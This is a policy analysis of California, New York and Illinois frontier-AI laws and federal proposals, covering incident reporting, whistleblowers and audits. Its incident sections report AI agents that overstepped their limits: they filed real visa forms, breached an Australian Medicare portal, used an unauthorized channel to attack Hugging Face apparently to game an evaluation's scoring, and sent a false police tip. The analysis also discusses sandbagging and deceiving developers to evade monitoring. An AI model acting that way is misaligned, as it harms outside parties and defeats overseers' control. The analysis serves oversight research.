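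In February 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. Before 2026 this would have been an argument about a company's voluntary policy, but SB 53 made it a possible violation of state law. However, OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence itself, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so The Midas Project could not ask a judge to decide what the sentence meant.

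### What the first year can show

California has no official list of the companies that must publish a framework. The number is probably small, because few companies make frontier models and only those above a revenue threshold count as large developers. Starting in 2027, New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed identity statements.

The number of published frameworks would be a poor measure of SB 53's effect, because companies were already publishing them. The testing organization METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, before the law took effect. The legislature's stated reason for a mandate was inconsistent reporting, not a lack of frameworks. Suppose the law covers eight developers and all have frameworks, but six had them before. The law could then have produced at most two of the frameworks, plus any improvements in the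 other six. Measuring those improvements would require comparing each company's framework before and after January 2026.

In 2025, outside experts graded the leading developers' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute, and none earned more than a C+. These grades provide a rough baseline, but the institute campaigns for strict regulation and chose what to grade, so they are more useful for tracking a company over time than for judging the industry. If grades rose after the law took effect, that would be modest evidence that mandatory publication improves safety practices, although customer pressure or a frightening incident could also raise them.

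The state has been slower to produce its own evidence. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the serious incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both reports will combine cases and leave out names, so readers will not be able to tell which developer had the most cases. The Department of Technology must also start recommending changes to the definitions of a frontier model and its developer by 1 January 2027.

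The Carnegie study of the law's implementation, published in November 2026, is mostly about decisions still to come. Ziosi and colleagues expect early choices to shape how California manages these risks for years, especially which companies the law covers, how much detail frameworks must contain and how officials sort incoming incident reports. They want California to build its capacity for testing and assessment, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve too fast for a yearly review of definitions to keep up. They judge the law favorably overall, calling SB 53 "a critical first step". Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory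 group is at OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the study, since its recommendations would mean more scrutiny for the companies, but they are a reason to want a second assessment from people with fewer ties to these organizations.

None of this evidence can show whether the law has prevented a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of one was 5 percent a year before SB 53 and the law cut it in half. The chance of a year without a catastrophe would then be 97.5 percent, compared with 95 percent if the law did nothing, so one such year is almost no evidence of whether the law works. Even twenty such years in a row would be only about 1.7 times as likely with the law as without it. Researchers can find out much sooner whether companies obey the law and whether the documents contain anything new.

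The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which takes a free-market position, proposes a similar test of whether the reports reveal meaningful patterns in how models behave. SB 53 could fail that test even if every company complied fully, because the reports might not reveal any such patterns.

### From disclosure to standards

People who defend the order the states have followed mostly agree that disclosure is not enough. Like the California working group, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* and Singer and Phillips-Robins's *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) present SB 53 as valuable largely because it can provide evidence for later regulation.

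Frameworks could help a regulator write a standard. In each one, the developer has to state the level of ability at which it considers a model dangerous and what it does when a model reaches that level. If five companies require outside testing at that level and two do not, the regulator knows that the requirement is practical, because most of the industry already meets it, and knows which companies would have to change. Without the frameworks, it would have to guess or rely on what the companies' lobbyists told it. This works only if the frameworks are specific enough to compare, and the bad incentive described above encourages companies to make them vaguer. A legislature that wants disclosure to lead to standards should therefore care a great deal about New York's "in detail" requirement.

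In AEI's comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey gives different reasons for starting with mandated transparency. He argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and that a mandate holds developers to their safety commitments. The first reason is persuasive against a statute that lists particular tests or safeguards, which could be out of date within a year. It is weaker against a general duty such as the one New York repealed, because the meaning of "unreasonable risk" would adapt as models changed, much as "reasonable care" adapted to cars and aircraft. But under a general duty, a court would have to decide what is unreasonable before the industry had any settled practice to compare a developer with. Published frameworks would help to supply that comparison, so the better argument for putting disclosure first is that an adequacy rule would depend on it.

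ARI could accept all this and still doubt that the second step will come. Congress passes few laws, and a company that has complied with a disclosure rule can cite its compliance as proof that nothing more is needed. The state laws differ in how far they guard against this. Starting in 2028, New York's office must report every year on developments in the field and recommend any changes to the law, and the Illinois agency must do the same starting in 2029. California has the oldest law and the most experience, but it requires yearly advice only about definitions, and nobody in its government has a duty to tell the legislature when disclosure is no longer enough.

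### Protecting employees who report dangers

A developer's staff are the people most likely to know if its published framework is false. Whistleblower protection makes it illegal to stop employees from reporting a danger or a violation to someone who can act on it, or to punish them for doing so.

Whistleblower protection is one of the easiest rules to adopt early. It doesn't require a specialist agency, a definition of a safe model, or better tests. California and Illinois let employees use hotlines that the state attorneys general already run. Companies have to tell their staff about their rights and set up a channel for complaints. The experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues rated outside audits higher in some areas of risk, but audits need far more preparation.

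SB 53 protects employees who report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to fix it. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also let employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on its response, and inform its officers and directors of the report every quarter, except anyone accused in it.

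The rules of proof favor the employee. Suppose a safety tester reports that her company skipped a promised test, and the company dismisses her a month later. She has to show that her report was more likely than not one of the reasons. The company then has to prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. She can also ask for an order protecting her while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

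The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees that a colleague has altered a test result may not qualify, and contractors are not covered because they are not employees. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation of law. The remaining gap is for people outside the safety staff who report a danger that breaks no law, and such dangers may be common when developers set most of the standards themselves. SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to a journalist.

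Illinois copied most of this, but the version that its Senate passed leaves out the rules on proof, lawyers' fees and court orders. It also creates no right to sue under the Act and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a penalty, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. New York's amended law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law already protects employees in any job who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. That law does not require AI companies to set up an anonymous channel.

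The California attorney general's first yearly summary will be hard to interpret if it contains only a few reports. Employees may have seen little to worry about, or they may not have trusted the protection enough to use it. Surveying safety staff on whether they know about the channel and would use it could help distinguish between these explanations.

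## What recent incidents show about reporting rules

An incident reporting rule has to specify which events count, when the reporting period starts, who receives the report and what that office then does. Four incidents from 2026 suggest that American legislators designed the first two parts for much larger accidents than those that have happened so far.

### What counts as an incident

In SB 53, the California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four events:

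- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

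The New York State Senate used the same list in the amended RAISE Act. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives four matching triggers for Illinois's SB 315.

The first three triggers require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would not have to report the theft under the first trigger until somebody was injured. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill described the purpose as tracking "severe or high-risk events", but under the final wording most high-risk events count only once they cause harm. The fourth trigger can apply before any harm occurs, but it has several conditions, and a developer could dispute each of them.

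The emergency rule has the same limitation. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. In California and New York, this applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident, so their rules might not cover a model that had escaped and was about to cause its first injury.

The federal FRONTIER Act would cover more. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, which describes the July text, includes stolen weights and loss of control in the definition without mentioning injury. It also includes deception of the developer. The bill's November 2026 revision covers near misses and incidents that a company should have known about.

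The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to certain harms, including a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. One death is enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The difference matters for chatbots that give dangerous advice. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, cites the 2023 case of a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his own life. If a frontier model did the same today, its developer would probably have to report the death in Europe but not in California, because the developer would not have lost control of the model in any ordinary sense.

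### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

| | Deadline | When the clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
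| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No number of days in the summary | Not specified in the summary | New Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |

The Illinois starting date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A quick warning can do more good after an intrusion or a power failure than after a death, because the intrusion or failure may still be spreading. Companies that follow the Code must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. American state laws let a developer amend its first report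 but do not require a second.

The American reports can be very short. California's form asks for the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not ask for the cause or what the developer has changed since.

The public will not see these reports, because California's reporting section, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with parts blacked out. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may pass reports to the federal government or other state agencies. The reporting section does not require the office to investigate or give it power to make the developer fix anything.

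People other than developers also know about incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes reporting systems that also take information from users and victims. California allows this, and the online portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts confidential reports from anyone. However, Cal OES must review reports from companies but may ignore those from the public.

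### Four incidents in 2026

Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode and made it public in October.

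In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

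Also in July, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they later criticized the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

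### Whether the laws would have required a report

California's and the EU's duties were already in force when these incidents happened. The table applies each text to the public facts, as if the New York and Illinois laws had also been in force.

| Incident | California, within 15 days of discovery | New York and Illinois, within 72 hours of reasonable belief | EU Code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
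| Visa forms, May and August | No | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Medicare portal, June | Probably not | Probably not | Within 5 days, if the breach was serious | Probably |
| Hugging Face, July | Arguable | Arguable | Probably, within 5 days | Probably |
| Philadelphia tip, July | No | No | Probably not | Unclear |

The state laws would not clearly have required a report in any of the four cases. Nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception trigger could have applied. The false tip deceived the police, but that trigger applies only when the developer is deceived.

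The Hugging Face case comes closest to requiring a report. Communicating through an unauthorized channel might count as deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls, although agents that found an open channel and used it may not have deceived anyone. OpenAI could also argue that the agents were in an evaluation at the time. A regulator could reply that the evaluation was meant to test hacking, so it was not "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI. The behavior would also have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most people would expect a law on serious AI incidents to cover hundreds of agents breaking into another company, so it is a bad sign that lawyers could argue for months about whether this one does.

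The FRONTIER Act entries are "unclear" because they depend on what "loss of control" means. An agent that strays from a practice form onto a live website has escaped its intended limits, but the developer can still switch it off. The near-miss clause in the November revision makes a report more likely. The Philadelphia case also depends on training compute, because it involved Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's line of smaller, cheaper models. If Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with less than 10^26 FLOP, it is not a frontier model, and neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would require a report about the incident.

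A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip and then told the police within days or weeks. How often a company checks its agents' records matters more than whether it has to meet New York's 72-hour deadline or California's 15-day one. If incidents are spread evenly over time, a company that checks every 90 days will notice them 45 days late on average, and New York's deadline brings the average total delay to 48 days. A company that checks every week will notice them after 3.5 days on average, so the government would hear within about 18.5 days on average even under California's deadline.

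Starting the clock when a developer learns of an incident can discourage these checks, because a developer that never looks at its records discovers nothing to report. New York's "reasonable belief" test prevents a developer from delaying while its lawyers decide how to classify an event, but it still depends on what the developer has learned. The FRONTIER Act's revision would cover incidents that a developer should have known about, so it could no longer avoid the duty to report by failing to look.

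In the Medicare case, California's law would not have required anyone to tell Australia, even if OpenAI had reported the breach to the state on the day it happened. The law lists the bodies to which the state may pass a report, and the list does not include foreign governments. The reporting sections in California and New York also do not require a developer to tell the victim. In all four cases, an outside organization had the most immediate use for the information, because it could check its own systems for damage.

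### What the federal government has asked for

According to Hoefer, within days of the October disclosures the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), told developers to report any incident caused by their models at once and to repair the damage promptly. A few days later the task force held its first formal meeting and asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a procedure for companies to report hacks, breaches and similar events to federal officials.

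The demand is stricter than any of the state deadlines, but it is less clear about what a company must report, and Congress has passed no law on frontier models to support it. Many companies will probably comply anyway, because they have strong reasons to please the White House. Their compliance could weaken when the administration changes or loses interest, as happened with the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order.

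The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. The definition applies whether or not the actions affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

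If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the main cause of a control incident. This separates attacks, which call for defense against outsiders, from failures that call for better control of the model. The definition of a control incident also covers much more than hacking, including unauthorized payments and messages to strangers.

All four incidents appear to meet this definition, so the voluntary federal guidance covers cases that the binding state laws mostly miss. Under the guidance, companies should not only send a notice but also preserve evidence, work out what the agents did, and strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume work. They should also open a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents to them. The agencies advise each company to have a severity scale but left a common one to future work.

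California and New York could give federal guidance legal force. In both states, the agency that receives reports may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal standard violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. New York would still receive a copy of each federal report. California's law does not require copies, so the state might find it harder to produce its yearly summary.

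Federal officials have not settled who should report an incident when one company trains a model, another builds an agent with it, and a third uses the agent. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin announcing the resulting report, lists information sharing and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the topics for future work. The state laws place the duty on the developer, which may not know what its customers' agents are doing.

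### Why reporting could come first

Reporting places little burden on careful developers, because a company with no incidents files no reports. A company that investigates its failures already has most of the information a report requires. To require reports, the government does not need to decide how safe a model should be, and it needs fewer specialists to read a few reports than to test every model. These advantages may help explain why reporting had the highest agreement in the survey by Uuk and colleagues.

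Incident reports also provide evidence for applying other rules. Hoefer argues that they would give evaluators real behavior to test for, show standards bodies which precautions work, and help insurers price risks. Courts could use them to decide whether a failure was foreseeable. If ten reports described agents leaving a practice environment for a live website, a developer would struggle to argue that an eleventh case was unforeseeable. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience makes the more basic argument that the government should learn of new harms through an established reporting process, not from the news.

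The record would grow much faster if companies also had to report near misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one serious incident every two years and 30 near misses for each one. A rule that covers only serious incidents would give the government one report in two years. Including near misses would raise that to more than one a month.

Aviation provides the classic example. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines. The accident led to a national system for reporting close calls, which NASA has run since 1976.

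Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute found the details of how the agreement is used unclear. Such an agreement could spread a warning quickly, but it does not ensure that any government receives it.

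*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) goes further and argues for a compulsory system. It classes frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research as fields that pose extreme risks to national security. However, its proposed regime is for deployed models. At least three of the four incidents happened during testing, so a rule limited to deployed models could have missed them.

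### Where reporting systems fail

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14 percent of the events that harmed patients in a national sample, often because they didn't think the event was the kind they were supposed to report. Vague triggers therefore cause under-reporting even among people with nothing to hide, and the trigger "materially increased catastrophic risk" is vaguer than most of what nurses have to judge. Regulators could publish worked examples, starting with the Hugging Face case.

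Some companies will also have incidents they want to hide. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lost business and legal fees, and that it has a 20 percent chance of being caught if it stays silent. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, so the expected fine for silence is at most $200,000, and a company that cared only about money would not report. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day. If the company stayed silent for 60 days, the expected fine could reach $12 million, and reporting would be cheaper.

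Higher fines do not make reports more candid, though. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, so this concern is no longer hypothetical. Exempting a report from public records requests does not by itself keep it out of a lawsuit. In Illinois, developers must send their reports directly to the attorney general, who can sue them for violations.

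Aviation deals with this problem by keeping the agency that studies reports separate from the one that punishes violations. Pilots report to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The waiver would be easier to adopt for frontier AI than the anonymity, because there are many thousands of airline pilots but only a few companies that could have filed a report about a thousand agents in a cybersecurity test. A legislature could instead bar the use of a promptly filed report as evidence that the developer broke the reporting law, while leaving victims free to prove their case from other records. Hoefer notes that the Centre for the Governance of AI has also recommended covering near misses and encouraging early, candid reports.

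Broader triggers create the opposite problem, too many trivial reports. According to Hoefer, the White House task force is looking at both breaches and jailbreaks, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards. If a company's chatbot has a billion conversations a day and one in a million involves a jailbreak, a rule covering every jailbreak would require 1,000 reports a day from that company. NASA's system handles roughly 100,000 reports a year, but NASA has had decades to develop ways of sorting them. A new state office would do better to require prompt individual reports of serious control incidents and a monthly count of minor ones.

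Reports can help attackers if they describe a weakness that other companies have not yet fixed, and a government database of such reports would also be an attractive target for spies. These risks are a good reason to keep technical details confidential for a time, but not to withhold the date, the developer's name or the kind of harm. Companies and governments disclosed all four of these incidents without giving outsiders instructions for repeating them. California's anonymous yearly summaries therefore leave out information that attackers could not use, which makes it harder for customers to choose a safer developer.

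*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other fields and recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Officials could then check one source against another. For example, if Hugging Face reported an intrusion and OpenAI did not, the state would know to contact OpenAI. This would have worked less well in Philadelphia, where the police took the tip for spam and could not have known that an AI had sent it. In such cases, the government depends on the developer to search its own records.

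## Whether evaluations and outside audits are ready to be required

Developers write their own safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether these documents are true. Mandatory audits are the most common proposal for checking them. The experts surveyed in 2024 and early 2025 disagreed sharply about such audits, partly because "audit" can refer to several different tasks, and outsiders are much closer to being able to do some of them than others.

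### Testing, compliance and adequacy

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will spend two weeks trying to get each new model to help them make a pathogen. An evaluator tests the model and reports what it can do. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer hired the biologists, gave them two weeks and read their findings before release. Neither decides whether two weeks is long enough, which is a question about the framework's adequacy.

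ARI makes the same distinction between compliance and adequacy in its blueprint for federal law. An auditor can check compliance against the developer's own framework, but needs an outside standard to judge whether that framework is adequate. Without one, a developer whose auditor thinks two weeks is too short can look for another auditor who disagrees. The standard should also be public. Otherwise customers cannot know what the auditor compared an "adequate" framework with, and two companies with the same verdict may have met very different tests.

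Legislators could require compliance audits now. If they also required adequacy audits, each auditor would have to decide what counts as adequate, because the American laws in force don't set a standard for it.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest plan for outside audits. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes these audits, and several co-authors belong to organizations that assess models, so the group has an interest in the field's growth. Even so, the group openly acknowledges that auditors can do little so far.

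It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. At the lowest level, the auditor trusts most of what the company says, while at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be lying.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could catch | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Already, in early pilots |
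| 2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, all relevant staff | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

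Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Cost is a weak objection to auditing large companies. A developer that only just counts as "large" under the FRONTIER Act spends about $333 million a year on AI, and a $1 million audit would add 0.3 percent to that.

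Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes but are unlikely to find fraud, which is the bigger difficulty. If a legislature required audits today, it would get level 1 or at best level 2, but the public might well assume it had got level 4. Financial auditors have long faced this misunderstanding. Many people believe a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance.

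An auditor's finding can also be correct but mislead readers about the company, because the auditor examined only part of it or because something changed afterward. A company may have a well-guarded public model and an internal version with far wider permissions. It may secure its customer-facing service but not the servers that hold the model's weights. It may also loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers make decisions, and they want each finding to lapse when the facts behind it change.

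### What outside assessors have been able to do

The most developed trials involve two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, which tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the testers found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders notice problems a company's own staff miss, but it doesn't show how many the outsiders missed.

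METR tried something closer to an audit in 2025, when it reviewed the argument in Anthropic's report on the risk that its own model might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at level 1. Outside reviewers also examined OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems as well.

Access in these pilots was better than usual but still modest. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of assessors who had queried models through a standard API, seen some of a model's written reasoning, used versions without safeguards, read a few internal documents and relied on private assurances from the company, and they knew of one staff interview. Most other evaluators had the same access as any customer.

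Assessors were just as short of time. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. They lost some of that time to faulty connections and tight limits on the number of queries. Developers sometimes changed the model midway through a test, which made the earlier results useless. Many developers would not promise to keep the assessors' questions out of future training, so a later model might do well because it had been trained on them.

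METR's later investigation of the Hugging Face attack was easier than a routine audit in one respect, because everyone already knew the attack had happened. In a routine audit, the auditor has to find such an event first.

All these trials were voluntary. Developers chose the assessors and often influenced what they could publish. Some companies, including Google DeepMind, typically mention outside testers without naming them. "Third-party assessment" can also include useful work that is closer to contracting than to auditing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists providing extra expertise or staff when a developer is busy as one function of such assessment.

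### How far to trust a test result

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, despite years of work by universities, companies and governments. For example, a multiple-choice virology exam may measure how much a model remembers, while the danger depends on whether it can coach a beginner through a failed experiment.

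A finding of danger is much more trustworthy than a finding of safety. Testers who get a model to write a working attack program have shown that it can. If they fail, a more skilled tester might still succeed, or the behavior might be rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, testers who try it 1,000 times have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Once customers use the model a million times a day, the behavior will occur about 100 times a day.

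More test attempts would help evaluators detect rare behavior, but only if the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Some models may deliberately underperform to stay below a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging. Given the apparent motive for the Hugging Face attack, evaluators can no longer treat the possibility that models game tests as merely theoretical.

Tests this unreliable can still be useful in a law that gives more weight to evidence of danger than to a lack of it. Such a law could require developers to run tests, report the methods and results, and take precautions when a test reveals a dangerous ability. A law that let developers skip precautions because a test found no dangerous ability would rely on the least trustworthy kind of result.

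### Who would do the work

Nobody has published a reliable count of qualified frontier auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe a few government agencies and a few specialist private evaluators, naming METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Many of these evaluators cover only a few kinds of risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that the wider business of checking AI systems was fragmented and largely ad hoc. In August 2026, ARI judged that there was no healthy market for independent verification.

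The shortage of auditors is more serious for some requirements than for others. A law requiring an annual compliance audit of each of the seven companies Sexton counted would mean seven audits a year. Accounting and security firms already check records and interview staff, and they could hire a few AI specialists to help. ARI's plan for a mature system is far more demanding and would eventually involve two examinations of each developer in each of five risk areas, or 70 per cycle for seven developers.

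Having so few potential clients also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor as compromised if one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, all paying the same, would need at least ten clients to stay within 10 percent, and there may not be ten. To stay within 15 percent, it would have to audit all seven developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with other lines of business. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies they would examine.

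Government is also short of resources. CAISI's appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office on the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026. If a level 3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing seven developers would take $35 million, more than twice that amount. The draft would authorize $100 million and let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Authorization would not guarantee the money, because Congress decides spending separately.

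Some proposals would build evaluation capacity without waiting for a mandate. The European think tank interface wants governments to do this through grants and competitions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they depend less on the companies they assess. It says that safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. That overlooks government testing but is a fair description of the private market.

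### Illinois's audit clause

The yearly audits in Illinois's law begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the audit covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks and the company's internal controls, but not the quality of the framework itself.

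The safeguards on independence are sensible. In the text that the Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which also lists everyone involved and any conflicts of interest. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require this to happen on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Developers still choose their auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient even though the current fee doesn't depend on the result.

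That text also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. Auditors will have to adapt general rules about evidence and independence. These rules should work for checking whether a promised test took place, but less well for judging whether the developer ran it properly.

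The public will see a summary of the auditor's report and a copy redacted by the developer. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. If the auditor's most serious finding concerned weak security around model weights, the developer could have a legitimate reason to redact it, and the officials enforcing the law might never read it. Legislators could easily fix this by giving one office confidential access to the full report.

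Even so, the clause would improve on disclosure alone. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor could have read OpenAI's internal documents and asked staff how they had understood the ambiguous sentence before the release. But an audit would leave developers with the same incentive to promise very little.

### Three federal designs

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the July text of the FRONTIER Act, under which every large developer would undergo a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also hire a federally licensed IVO to assess continually whether their precautions were adequate. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time and would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of deciding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

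ARI would start with government examiners and let private verifiers assist only where an official had certified that there were enough of them. The government would always judge adequacy itself.

The White House has moved fastest on outside audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed a voluntary accord in September 2026, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

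| | FRONTIER Act, July text | ARI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the company | A private auditor, plus a licensed IVO for very large developers | Government examiners, later joined by accredited private verifiers | An auditor hired by the company |
| Who judges adequacy | The IVO | The government | Not specified |
| Standard | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Federal minimum standards, revised on a fixed cycle | Companies' own minimum standards, due 31 January 2027 |
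| How private examiners get paid | By the developer that hires them | From developers' fees, through a fund run by the regulator | By the company |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |

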